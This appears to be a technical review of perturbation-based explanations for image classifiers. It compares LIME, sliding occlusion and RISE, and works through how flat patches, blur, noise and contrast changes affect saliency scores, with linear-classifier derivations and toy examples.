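# Distortion-based versus patch-based perturbation for explaining image classifiers

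## How perturbing an image explains a classifier's prediction

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixels and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Perturbation-based explanation is a way to find which parts of a particular image produced one of those probabilities. A program called an explainer alters some regions of the image, runs the classifier on the altered copy and records how the output changes. If the probability of "dog" drops sharply whenever the dog's face is missing, the output depended on the face.

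Perturbation methods treat the classifier as a black box, that is, a function f that takes an image x and returns a number, here the probability of the class under study. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, give the example of a car manufacturer that may have to validate a supplier's model without access to its weights. Perturbation methods can require a lot of computation, since one explanation can take thousands of runs of the classifier.

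Every pixel in an image must have a value, so an explainer that alters a region has to replace its contents with something. Most explainers overwrite the region with a flat colour, which is patch-based perturbation. In *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) proposed blurring the region, adding noise to it or changing its contrast, which is distortion-based perturbation. They argue that images full of flat patches are out-of-distribution, meaning unlikely under the distribution the classifier's training images came from, and that explanations fitted to such images are inconsistent. Researchers dispute whether more realistic samples give better explanations, and the answer depends on details of how these explainers work.

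Perturbing an image usually produces a saliency map, an image-sized map that scores how much each region contributed to the prediction. In an example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), ResNet-50, a standard network, predicted a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The saliency map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and Petsiuk, Das and Saenko suspect that the network's training data held few black sheep.

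### LIME, step by step

The dispute centres on an explainer called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME fits a simple, usually linear, surrogate model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a single image, and takes the explanation from the surrogate. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the steps and default settings of the published software, which differ in places from the 2016 paper.

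LIME first divides the image into superpixels, which are groups of adjacent, similar pixels that it treats as single features. The default algorithm, quickshift, places every pixel in a five-dimensional space (three coordinates for colour, two for position) and groups the pixels around the densest points. This reduces a 224 × 224 image from 50,176 pixels to perhaps a hundred superpixels, and the explanation needs only one number for each.

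LIME then draws random masks, 1,000 by default. Each mask is a list that gives every superpixel a 1 if LIME keeps its pixels or a 0 if LIME alters them. Some papers, including *Inpainting Insights* (2026), use the opposite convention. LIME sets each entry by an independent flip of a fair coin, so a typical sample has about half of its superpixels altered. This is a much larger change than the word "local" in the method's name suggests.

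LIME builds an altered image from each mask. It keeps the original pixels of superpixels marked 1 and fills each superpixel marked 0 with its mean colour, or with a single colour such as black if the user specifies one. LIME then runs the classifier on all 1,000 images and stores each output with its mask.

Each sample also gets a weight, so that images closer to the original count for more in the fit. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a distance between the sample and the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. The 2016 paper suggests the Euclidean distance for images, but the software uses the cosine distance between the mask and a list of all ones. If the mask alters a fraction t of the superpixels, this distance is 1 − √(1 − t). With the default width (σ² = 0.125), a sample gets a weight of 0.98 if a tenth of its superpixels are altered, 0.50 if half are, and 0.02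 if nine tenths are.

Coin flips rarely produce those extremes, though. With 100 superpixels, more than 95% of the masks alter between 40 and 60 of them, so nearly all the weights lie between 0.34 and 0.67 and the weighting has little effect. Garreau and Mardaoui also point out that the weight depends only on how many superpixels the mask alters. A sample that has lost fifty superpixels of sky gets the same weight as one that has lost fifty superpixels that include the whole dog, and lightly blurring fifty superpixels gives the same weight as blacking them out. Kleinlein and colleagues therefore also try a perceptual distance as D, which compares the two images roughly as people would.

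The last step is a regression. LIME looks for coefficients β, one per superpixel plus an intercept, that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

where zᵢ is the i-th mask, yᵢ the classifier's output on the image built from it, πᵢ the sample's weight, and λ‖β‖² a penalty on large coefficients. This is ridge regression. The default λ is 1, and with 1,000 samples against a hundred or so coefficients the penalty hardly matters. (The 2016 paper used a different fit: a Lasso regression, which drives most coefficients to zero, first selected K superpixels, and least squares then set their coefficients.) Painting every superpixel with its coefficient gives the saliency map, although users often look only at the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

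What does such a coefficient measure? Garreau and Mardaoui derived an exact expression, and it becomes simple when the samples are many and σ is so large that all weights are equal. The coefficient of superpixel j is then

βⱼ = 2 (E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f])

or twice the gap between the average output over masks that keep superpixel j and the average output over all masks. Since a fair coin keeps the superpixel in half of the samples, this equals the average output with j kept minus the average output with j altered.

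To illustrate the formula, suppose a classifier returns 1 when three particular superpixels are all intact and 0 otherwise. If a mask keeps one of the three, the other two are both kept a quarter of the time. If a mask alters it, the output is always 0. Each of the three therefore gets a coefficient of 1/4, and every other superpixel gets 0. For a shape spread over p superpixels, the coefficient of each is 1/2^(p−1). Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME with 1,000 samples and black replacement on a shape detector of this sort, using an image of a handwritten digit, and got coefficients close to this value. LIME finds the right regions in this example, but their coefficients of 1/4 are smaller than the effect of altering any one of the three superpixels in the original image, which would change the output from 1 to 0.

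These explanations describe the surrogate, which may fit the classifier badly. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) stresses that LIME first approximates the classifier and then interprets the approximation. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend estimating how well the surrogate fits on the samples and showing the user that estimate. They also point out that no set of superpixels could explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is everywhere in the image and the presence or absence of particular regions does not account for the label.

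### Sliding occlusion and RISE

Sliding occlusion is older and simpler than LIME. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". Each position of the square is a mask with one altered region, and the drop in the output is that region's score. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a gradient-based method, compares squares from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels in an appendix and reports that 35 × 35 is a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. With a 64 × 64 square that moves 8 pixels at a time over a 224 × 224 image, the classifier runs 441 times if the square stays inside the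 frame.

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, uses random masks like LIME's but has neither superpixels nor a surrogate. It draws a 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to a little more than the size of the image, and crops it at a random offset. The resulting mask has soft edges and values between 0 and 1, and its cells fall in a different place each time. Switching single pixels on and off independently would be worse for two reasons: slight changes in pixel values can cause large swings in a classifier's output, and the number of possible masks would be astronomical. RISE multiplies the image by each mask, runs the classifier, and averages the masks in proportion to the outputs:

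S(u) ≈ (1 / (N·E[M])) Σᵢ f(x·Mᵢ) Mᵢ(u)

Here N is the number of masks, Mᵢ(u) is the value of the i-th mask at pixel u, and E[M], the average value of a mask, corrects for how often each pixel is visible. For masks of zeros and ones, S(u) estimates the average output when pixel u is visible. The experiments used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

If all three methods alter whole superpixels, occlusion gives each of the toy classifier's three relevant superpixels a score of 1, the full drop in output. LIME gives each of them 1/4 and the rest 0. RISE also gives each of them 1/4, but it gives the rest 1/8, the chance that a mask keeps all three relevant superpixels. With shared masks and equal weights, a LIME coefficient is twice the RISE score minus a constant, so the two methods would rank regions identically. In practice, their maps differ because of the masks, the replacement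 content, the weighting and the number of samples. All three methods are still in use, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) includes them in a benchmark on current network types.

### One formula and three choices

A single formula covers the altered images of all three methods:

x̃ = m·x + (1 − m)·T(x)

The mask m here is the same size as the image, every pixel in a superpixel or grid cell has that region's value, and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. The replacement operator T is the rule that produces the content shown in an altered region. Each pixel keeps its original value where m is 1, takes its value from T(x) where m is 0, and is a blend of the two where m is in between. Brunke and colleagues write the same equation with a "baseline image" in place of T(x).

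Suppose a mask alters a superpixel with mean brightness 0.5 that contains a pixel of brightness 0.8. Replacing the superpixel with its mean colour changes the pixel's brightness to 0.5, and replacing it with black changes it to 0. Halving the contrast around the mean changes it to 0.65, so the pixel is still brighter than the mean and a pattern in the superpixel remains visible, but fainter.

The formula and the weighting separate three choices in designing an explainer: which regions to alter (m), what to show there (T), and how to weight the samples (D). The choice of m varies considerably even within LIME. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* uses another segmentation algorithm, SLIC, with at most 150 superpixels. It keeps each superpixel with probability 0.7, so its 1,200 samples lose about 30% of their superpixels, compared with half under LIME's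 defaults. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares segmentation strategies for images of documents. Only LIME has a D, since occlusion and RISE don't weight samples by distance.

The constant colour that replaces masked pixels can depend on the implementation. Brunke and colleagues note that RISE multiplies the image by its masks after the network's preprocessing. If that preprocessing subtracts a mean colour from every pixel, as it does for the ResNet-50 in their experiments, a value of zero represents the mean colour rather than the black that a reader of the formula might assume.

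*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) instead classifies 26 explanation methods by how each removes features, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. LIME for images, occlusion and RISE all explain the prediction and fill removed regions with default values or zeros. They differ in how they summarise influence. LIME fits an additive model, occlusion removes one region at a time, and RISE takes the mean output when a pixel is included. In this scheme, T is the way features are removed, and the weighting by D is part of how LIME summarises influence.

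Because the choices are separable, an experimenter can change T and leave the segmentation, the masks and the regression alone. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) changes only T, replacing LIME's grey fill with synthesised content. Patch-based and distortion-based perturbation are also two choices of T. Patch-based perturbation fills the region with a constant colour, such as black, grey or the region's own mean, while distortion-based perturbation degrades the existing pixels, for example by blurring them, adding noise or lowering their contrast. Another option is inpainting, in which a generative model predicts the region's content from its surroundings.

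The choice of T also changes what a zero in the mask means. A patch removes the region's content, except perhaps for its average colour, whereas a blur leaves some of it, so the coefficient measures how much the output depends on what the blur removed, such as fine texture. Garreau and Mardaoui conclude from their formula that the coefficient can be near zero even for a region that matters to the prediction, if the replacement is close to the original pixels. This problem occurs everywhere in the image with a very mild distortion, and wherever the superpixel was already nearly uniform with a mean-colour patch. More realistic samples can therefore provide a weaker test of whether the region matters.

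"Distortion" can refer to the degradation of an image. In rate-distortion explanations such as CartoonX (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, 2022), it instead means the change in the classifier's output after a perturbation.

### Faithfulness and robustness

Claims that one method is better than another are usually based on faithfulness or robustness. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the classifier's output depends on. Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the image, the random samples or the settings change in ways that should not matter.

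A map can be robust without being faithful, or the reverse. A program that painted the same bright disc in the centre of every photograph would be perfectly robust, but its maps would reveal nothing about any classifier. Guided backpropagation, which traces an output back through the network under a modified rule, has a similar problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the finding that its maps look much the same after the network's weights are replaced with random values, so the maps can depend little on what the network learned. Conversely, the plain gradient of the output with respect to each pixel gives exactly the classifier's response to an infinitesimal change in that pixel, but it can differ sharply between two nearly identical images. Showing that a new replacement operator makes maps more robust therefore does not show that it makes them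 more faithful.

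## Replacing regions with a flat patch

The simplest patch colour for a patch-based explainer is black. Another option is grey, which can mean the midpoint of the brightness scale, the average colour of the training images, or the average colour of the photograph being explained. Chaves, in *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*, notes that a photograph's average is usually a shade of grey because mixing varied colours gives a result closer to the centre of the colour space. By default, LIME instead fills each hidden superpixel with that superpixel's own mean colour. *GLIME* (2023), a paper on a more stable variant of LIME, lists black, the superpixel's average and a blurred copy of the superpixel as the common choices.

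The patch's colour determines what the region's score measures. A black patch removes all of the region's light, so the score measures how much the output depends on the region being brighter than black. With a fixed grey, the score measures how much the output depends on the region differing from a typical colour, and with the photograph's mean colour, on the region differing from the rest of the picture. Filling a superpixel with its own mean colour removes only the variation around that mean, so the score measures how much the output depends on detail inside the region. Chaves also tried the average colour of the neighbouring superpixels, which tests whether it matters that a region stands out from its surroundings.

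Brunke and colleagues found no systematic rule in the literature for choosing a replacement. The usual requirement is neutrality, meaning that the classifier gives the class under study a probability near zero when the replacement covers the whole image. But several replacements can meet this requirement and still produce different saliency maps. Even an input of all zeros can activate a network, because its layers add constant terms.

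### The coefficient for a linear classifier

The effect of the colour is easiest to work out for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = Σᵤ λᵤxᵤ

Here λᵤ is the weight of pixel u and has nothing to do with the ridge penalty λ. For a pixel u in superpixel j, the general formula for altered images has m = zⱼ and can be rearranged as

x̃ᵤ = T(x)ᵤ + zⱼ(xᵤ − T(x)ᵤ)

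Putting this into f and collecting the pixels of each superpixel gives

f(x̃) = f(T(x)) + Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ, with βⱼ = Σᵤ λᵤ(xᵤ − T(x)ᵤ),

where the sum for βⱼ runs over the pixels u in superpixel j. The first term, f(T(x)), is the output when the mask alters every superpixel, and it is the same for all samples. The rest has one term per superpixel, which is exactly the form of LIME's surrogate model. With enough different masks, and leaving aside the small ridge penalty, the regression therefore fits without error, and βⱼ is the coefficient that LIME reports. For a colour image the sum also runs over the three colour channels.

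Garreau and Mardaoui derive the same expression by computing LIME's limit for a very large number of samples, and note that it does not depend on the width σ of the weighting. This follows from the derivation above, because if the surrogate fits every sample exactly, giving some samples more weight than others does not change it. The derivation requires only that the replacement image stay the same from mask to mask, so it also holds for a blur.

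Setting every zⱼ to 1 shows that the coefficients add up to f(x) − f(T(x)). If the replacement is neutral, meaning that f(T(x)) is zero, they add up to the entire output, f(x). The coefficient each region gets still depends on the replacement colour, as a four-pixel image can show.

Superpixel A has pixels (0.9, 0.1) and weights (1, −1), and superpixel B has pixels (0.8, 0.8) and weights (0.5, 0.5). Each contributes 0.8 to an output of 1.6. The scores under five patch colours are as follows.

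| Patch colour | Score of A | Score of B | Output with both patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Mean of the image (0.65) | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| White (1) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Each superpixel's own mean (0.5 for A, 0.8 for B) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

A's score is the same for any flat patch. Its weights cancel, so the classifier responds only to the difference between A's two pixels, and a flat patch removes that difference. B's score is 0.8 minus the brightness of the patch, so a white patch makes it negative. This suggests that B is evidence against the class, although both of its weights are positive. Because B is uniform, LIME leaves its pixels unchanged when it fills B with its mean colour. B then scores 0 and doesn't show up on the map, although it contributed half of the output.

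That zero is defensible if the score is meant to measure dependence on detail, because B has no detail to lose. But people usually read a saliency map to see which regions mattered, and they would conclude that B didn't. Black patches similarly fail to detect the importance of regions that are already black. Garreau and Mardaoui showed this on an image of a handwritten digit, using a linear function whose weights grew towards the lower right corner. They ran LIME five times with black replacement and got the coefficients that the formula predicts. One superpixel near that corner contained only black pixels, and its coefficient was zero even though its weights were large.

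A patch of a fixed colour can miss regions that are already that colour, while a patch of the region's mean colour can miss uniform regions of any colour, which LIME's segmentation tends to produce.

Real classifiers are not linear, so the formula is only a guide to how LIME behaves on them. Garreau and Mardaoui extend it by replacing λᵤ with the network's gradient at pixel u, averaged along a straight path from the image to its replacement. Multiplied by xᵤ − T(x)ᵤ, this average is the score that an older explanation method, integrated gradients, gives to the pixel. They compare the top five superpixels from this approximation with LIME's top five on 1,000 images from each of two datasets, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of superpixels the two lists share by the number that appear in either. The index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on small images, 0.71 for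 a 12-layer network on the same images, and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large network, on ordinary photographs. Two unrelated lists would score about 0.05. The difference between a region and its patch therefore accounts for much of LIME's output for small networks and less of it for large ones.

### A patch colour close to the original

The blind spot for uniform regions also occurs in photographs. Chaves looked through 5,500 ImageNet test images for ones that resembled their mean-colour replacements, and picked out about 100. She later automated the search by measuring the distance between each image and its replacement, and ran LIME on the 300 images with the smallest distances. In the two searches, she found 12 images on which default LIME failed to highlight the important region.

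In one example, a tarantula sits inside a single superpixel. The spider is nearly black, so filling the superpixel with its mean colour leaves a dark spider-shaped blot. InceptionV3 still ranked "tarantula" among its five most probable classes. When Chaves used the average colour of the neighbouring superpixels instead, the blot almost vanished and no kind of spider remained in the top five, which included "syringe", "petri dish" and "soup bowl".

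Chaves then picked a colour by hand for each of the 12 images to make the object blend into its background. She judged by eye that LIME found the right superpixels in 11 of them. Choosing colours by hand is impractical for more than a few images, so she also tried six automatic rules, each of which improved the explanations for 9 to 11 of the 12 images. The mean colour of the whole image was among the weakest rules. Averaging the neighbours' colours can also give a poor match, since a region between blue and yellow surroundings gets a grey patch. She preferred the median of the neighbours' colours, which is the neighbour colour with the smallest total distance to the others.

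These counts are biased towards the alternatives, because Chaves chose 12 images on which the default fails. A comparison on 500 ordinary images better shows how much the colour matters in general. The top five superpixels under her preferred rule and under default LIME had a Jaccard index slightly above 0.4, about what two lists of five have when they share three entries. The two runs differed only in patch colour and random masks. The comparison doesn't show which list is better.

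### An outline that gives the object away

The hand-picked colour fixed every image except one, which shows a band-aid. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau test eight automatic colours on that image. One is black, and three are the mean colours of the superpixel itself, the whole image and the neighbouring superpixels. The other four are the median colours of the pixels along the image's border, the superpixels along the border, the neighbouring superpixels and all the superpixels in the image. LIME didn't rank the band-aid's superpixel first with any of the eight. The classifier's gradient suggests that this region does influence the prediction, and the paper's own inpainting method ranked it first.

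The paper gives two reasons why LIME can miss a region, and both are relevant to this image. The replacement colour may be too close to the original, which is why Chaves's search turned up the image. The shape of a superpixel may also reveal its content. The band-aid fills one superpixel, so a patch over it has the outline of a band-aid, and Chaves observes that it looks like one whatever its colour. Her hand-picked colours were enough for the other 11 images but not for this one, which suggests that the outline is why LIME missed the band-aid.

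An outline of this kind lowers the coefficient, as a badly matched colour does. If the classifier recognises a band-aid whether LIME keeps the superpixel or alters it, the coefficient measures only a small difference. A user would then read the low score to mean that the band-aid hardly mattered. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue more generally that the shape of a mask can leak information about the class and so distort estimates of how much a network relies on the features behind the mask.

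Good segmentation makes the problem worse, because a superpixel that closely follows an object's boundary preserves its silhouette. Sliding occlusion and RISE probably suffer less from it because their squares and grid cells ignore boundaries, although a square that cuts across an object may leave enough of it to recognise. The band-aid example is also only one image, which the researchers knew to be difficult. It shows that eight reasonable colours can all fail on the same image, but not how often this happens.

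### Edges the classifier reacts to

A flat patch also adds a sharp boundary to the image wherever it meets the photograph. LIME's defaults produce many such boundaries because, for any two neighbouring superpixels, half of the samples keep one and alter the other. Most of these experiments use convolutional networks, which contain filters that respond to edges.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that such networks seem to base their predictions on the pattern of the patches instead of the remaining image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an example from that paper, a photograph of a flatworm with regions removed. ResNet-50 predicted "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", and it was wrong whether the missing regions were the most important, the least important or randomly chosen. If the true class has a very low probability in nearly every sample,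 LIME's regression has little to fit except noise. Accordingly, the 2022 paper found LIME's explanations in this setting to be inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

Balasubramanian and Feizi hypothesize that the abrupt step from image to zeros triggers the network's edge-sensitive filters. When they blanked out the central square of a dog photograph at every layer of ResNet-50, a bright line appeared along the top edge of the square in the activations after the first block of layers. As a remedy, they padded the visible part of the image with averages of its neighbouring values, so that it fades out without a step. The bright line disappeared, and this padding worked much better than zeros in their comparisons.

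They also removed 16 × 16 patches from images in different orders. Accuracy fell faster when the patches were removed in random order than when the most important ones went first, the opposite of what one would expect. The important patches tend to lie next to each other, so removing them leaves one large hole, whereas random removal leaves scattered black squares that look like a maze or a crossword. Grey patches reduced accuracy less than black ones.

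Their full method, layer masking, carries the mask through the network so that each layer processes only the visible part of the image and its padding. With it, ResNet-50 kept its ImageNet accuracy above 70% with up to half of the input removed in random 16 × 16 patches. However, the method requires access to the network's internals, so it can't be used on a black-box model.

The reaction also depends on how the patch colour and the shape of the superpixels combine. According to Chaves, *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* found that for about 20.5% of LIME's samples, the most probable class was one of only three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods (a fungus). Chaves attributes this to the experiment's combination of grey patches and nearly rectangular superpixels, which produced images that look like unfinished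 jigsaws. Default LIME uses irregular superpixels and mean colours, which may cause less of this, so the figure may not be typical of all flat patches.

An explainer that cannot see inside the network can still soften the edges of its masks, as RISE does. In *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) investigated which parts of RISE account for its success and whether other methods could use them. They explained the top prediction of three older networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one per class. They divided each image into either a 7 × 7 grid or 49 SLIC superpixels. They softened the grid masks with either RISE's smooth enlargement or a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and the SLIC masks with the filter only. Altered pixels faded towards the average colour of ImageNet,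 most strongly at the centre of a region. The researchers crossed these options with four ways of sampling masks, several sample sizes and five rules for turning outputs into scores, including LIME's regression and RISE's average.

A soft mask lets individual pixels be scored by weighting each region's score by how strongly the mask affected the pixel. Pihlgren and Främling compared such per-pixel maps with maps that give a whole region one score. To grade a map, they hid the image's pixels in stages from 0% to 100%, starting with the lowest scores, and averaged the probability of the original class over the ten resulting images. They repeated this starting with the highest scores and subtracted the second average from the first, so a larger difference indicates a better map.

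Per-pixel maps did better in all 15 combinations of region type and scoring rule, by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. With LIME's regression, the grade rose from 14.9 to 16.5 on the grid with RISE's enlargement, from 15.0 to 16.8 on the grid with the Gaussian filter, and from 17.4 to 18.2 on SLIC superpixels. The number of masks mattered far more. With random masks, LIME's grade was 25.8 for the largest samples (4,000 masks, or 8,000 for ResNet-50) and 6.8 for 50 masks.

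Despite the paper's title, these numbers don't isolate the effect of smooth edges, because every combination used soft masks, including those behind the one-score-per-region maps, and the tables contain no hard-edged control. The gain comes from per-pixel scoring, which soft masks make possible, and part of it may come from how the test grades the maps. A map with one score per region leaves thousands of pixels tied, and the test hides tied pixels in an arbitrary order, whereas a per-pixel map ranks them. Pihlgren and Främling acknowledge that per-pixel scores may have an advantage in the calculation that people using the maps would never notice.

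Softening an edge also weakens the removal. In an image 224 pixels wide, a grid cell is 32 pixels across. If the mask alters a single cell, a Gaussian filter of that width leaves about a fifth of the original pixel values at the centre of the cell and slightly more than half at the middle of each side.

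## Distorting regions with blur, noise or lower contrast

A flat patch does not look like part of a photograph, even with a softened edge. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) argued that the meaning of an explanation depends on the meaning of the changes made to the input, so changes that resemble a "naturalistic or plausible imaging effect" would give a more meaningful explanation. They could not simulate the same scene with an object missing, so they used a constant average colour, random noise and a blur instead.

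Only their blur distorts the existing pixels. Their noise operator replaces the pixels in a region with independent random values, which removes the content as completely as a patch does. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, using a Gaussian (bell curve) with a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels in images 224 pixels wide. The mask controls the standard deviation, so a mask value between 0 and 1 gives a milder blur. Blending a sharp copy with a blurred one would instead leave fine detail faintly visible.

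Fong and Vedaldi use the classifier's gradient to search for a small mask that makes the class probability collapse, whereas LIME draws masks at random. The search can succeed without hiding the object if it finds a mask whose shape disrupts the network's prediction. In one example that used a constant colour, the search put sharp marks in the sky and left the pole in the picture intact. They report that constant colours and noise cause this more easily than blur because they create sharp colour contrasts. They used blur by default and restricted the search to smooth masks that still work when shifted by a few pixels.

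They then tested whether the regions found this way depend on the operator. They simplified their masks to on-off shapes and used them to edit 5,000 ImageNet images with each of the three operators. The class probability fell quickly under all three, so a region found with a strong blur usually also matters when noise or a flat colour covers it. They also compared ordinary sliding occlusion with a version that blurs a soft-edged circle. On about 20,000 images, the highest point of the map fell on an object of the right class 45.4% of the time with the blurred circle and 44.5% with ordinary occlusion. This is weak evidence for blur, because the difference is small and the occluder's shape and softness changed along with its content.

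### Distorted superpixels in LIME

Kleinlein and colleagues built distortion into LIME. They write that the ideal replacement for a superpixel would be a sample from the distribution of real images. Since nobody can sample from that distribution directly, they transform the superpixel's own pixels with distortions that often occur in photographs. They keep LIME's segmentation and random masks, but each mask now marks which superpixels to distort.

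They used three kinds of distortion. The first adds Gaussian noise, with settings of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The second is a Gaussian blur, which averages over a square of pixels (the kernel) measuring 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 11 × 11. The third changes the contrast, where a setting of 0.5 halves it and 1 leaves it unchanged. They applied the scheme to a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of square tiles, and measured how much its maps changed between clean photographs and distorted copies.

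The noise operator is ambiguous because the description calls its settings "mean intensity values". Taken literally, a mean of 0.1 brightens the region by a tenth of the brightness range on average. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, the average brightness stays the same and the region becomes moderately grainy. If it is the variance, which some image software uses to specify noise, the standard deviation is 0.32 and the noise would obscure most of the region's content. A linear classifier would score these three versions differently.

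The blur and contrast distortions are also not fully specified. A kernel size limits how far a blur reaches but does not fix its standard deviation. Common software pairs an 11-pixel kernel with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, a fifth of what Fong and Vedaldi used. With a hundred superpixels in a 224 × 224 image, each superpixel is about 22 pixels across, so even the largest kernel spans only half of one. For contrast, it is unclear whether pixel values move towards the superpixel's own mean or the mean of the whole photograph, which many image libraries use.

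### The coefficients for a linear classifier

The formula derived for flat patches shows how these choices matter. With a linear classifier, a superpixel's coefficient is the sum of λᵤ(xᵤ − T(x)ᵤ) over its pixels, so it depends only on the part of the image that the distortion removes. As before, this ignores the ridge penalty and assumes that the replacement image is the same for every mask. It also assumes that no pixel value is clipped at black or white.

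Lowering the contrast is the simplest case. If the explainer multiplies every pixel's distance from its superpixel's mean by c, then

xᵤ − T(x)ᵤ = (1 − c)(xᵤ − mean of superpixel j)

and the coefficient is 1 − c times the one that a mean-colour patch would give. Halving the contrast therefore gives exactly half of default LIME's coefficient for every superpixel. The map has the same pattern and the same ranking as before, and the same blind spot for uniform regions. If the contrast moves towards the mean of the whole photograph instead, the coefficients are half of those for a patch in the photograph's mean colour. A uniform region can then get a score, because lowering the contrast shifts its brightness.

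A blur takes away fine detail and leaves coarse structure. How much survives depends on the scale of the pattern. For stripes that repeat every P pixels, a Gaussian blur with standard deviation w leaves a fraction

exp(−2π²w²/P²)

of their contrast. With w = 2, stripes 8 pixels apart keep 29% of their contrast and stripes 32 pixels apart keep 93%. A linear classifier's coefficient then includes 71% of what the fine stripes contribute to the output but only 7% of what the coarse ones contribute. With w = 10, the fine stripes disappear and the coarse ones keep 15%. A light blur of a dog thus tests the classifier's use of the fur much more than its use of the dog's shape, and both blurs leave the average colour of a large region nearly unchanged.

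Noise behaves differently because it adds to the image without removing anything. For noise with a mean of zero, the average of T(x) is x, so the expected coefficient is zero for every superpixel, however heavily the classifier weights it. A single run can still give nonzero coefficients. If the explainer reuses one noise pattern for all masks, each coefficient equals −Σᵤ λᵤεᵤ, where εᵤ is the noise at pixel u, so the map is random. If it draws new noise for every sample, the replacement image varies and the surrogate cannot fit exactly, but the coefficients approach zero as the number of samples grows.

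The four-pixel image from the discussion of patch colours illustrates these results. Superpixel A has pixels (0.9, 0.1) with weights (1, −1), and superpixel B has pixels (0.8, 0.8) with weights (0.5, 0.5), so each contributes 0.8 to the output of 1.6. For the blur, suppose the pixels lie in a row and each becomes half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, with the end pixels repeated beyond the border.

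| Replacement | Score of A | Score of B | Output with both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each superpixel's own mean colour | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Contrast halved about each superpixel's mean | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Contrast halved about the image's mean | 0.4 | 0.075 | 1.125 |
| Blur over three pixels | 0.575 | 0.0875 | 0.9375 |
| Zero-mean noise, on average | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

B is uniform and has no detail for a blur to remove, but it still gets a small score because the blur spreads A's dark pixel across the boundary. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026), which scores concepts such as "smiling" by hiding the regions that show them, describes the same leak. It blurs the whole image before copying the blurred pixels into the region, so content from just outside can enter. Blurring each superpixel separately would prevent this, and B would score 0 and A 0.4.

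If the noise settings really are means, a setting of 0.1 raises every pixel by 0.1 on average. A's score remains 0, because its weights cancel, but B's becomes −0.1. B would then look like evidence against the class, as it did with a white patch.

Blur averages pixels and lower contrast moves them towards a mean, so only noise can push a pixel out of range. After clipping, noise can only brighten a black pixel and darken a white one, by 0.04 on average for a standard deviation of 0.1. Clipped noise therefore also reduces contrast slightly, most strongly near black and white. In the example, it would give A an average score of about 0.02 and leave B's close to zero.

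### Noise and a curved classifier

Neural networks aren't linear, so noise can change their average output even if it has a mean of zero. For a smooth classifier and weak noise with standard deviation s, expanding f to second order gives an average score of about

−½ s² Σᵤ ∂²f/∂xᵤ²

where the sum runs over the pixels in the region. The first-order terms, which describe how strongly the output depends on each pixel, cancel, and what remains is the curvature. If the photograph sits on a peak of the class probability, any disturbance lowers the output and the region gets a positive score. If it sits in a dip, the score is negative.

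The sign of a score can mislead, because noise can give a negative score to a region that drives the prediction. Suppose that A's contribution to the output were the square of the difference between its two pixels, which is 0.64. A mean-colour patch removes the difference, so A would score 0.64. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average squared difference to 0.66, so A would score −0.02. The same could happen with a classifier that responds to rough texture, since noise is a rough texture.

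### Removing information or keeping the image natural

Kleinlein and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger distortion masks more of the superpixel's information but also moves the image further towards the edge of the distribution of natural images. Reducing the contrast to zero turns the superpixel into a flat patch of colour, and a very wide blur nearly does the same. The strength of the blur or contrast reduction therefore determines where the result falls between the original photograph and the flat patches these distortions are meant to replace.

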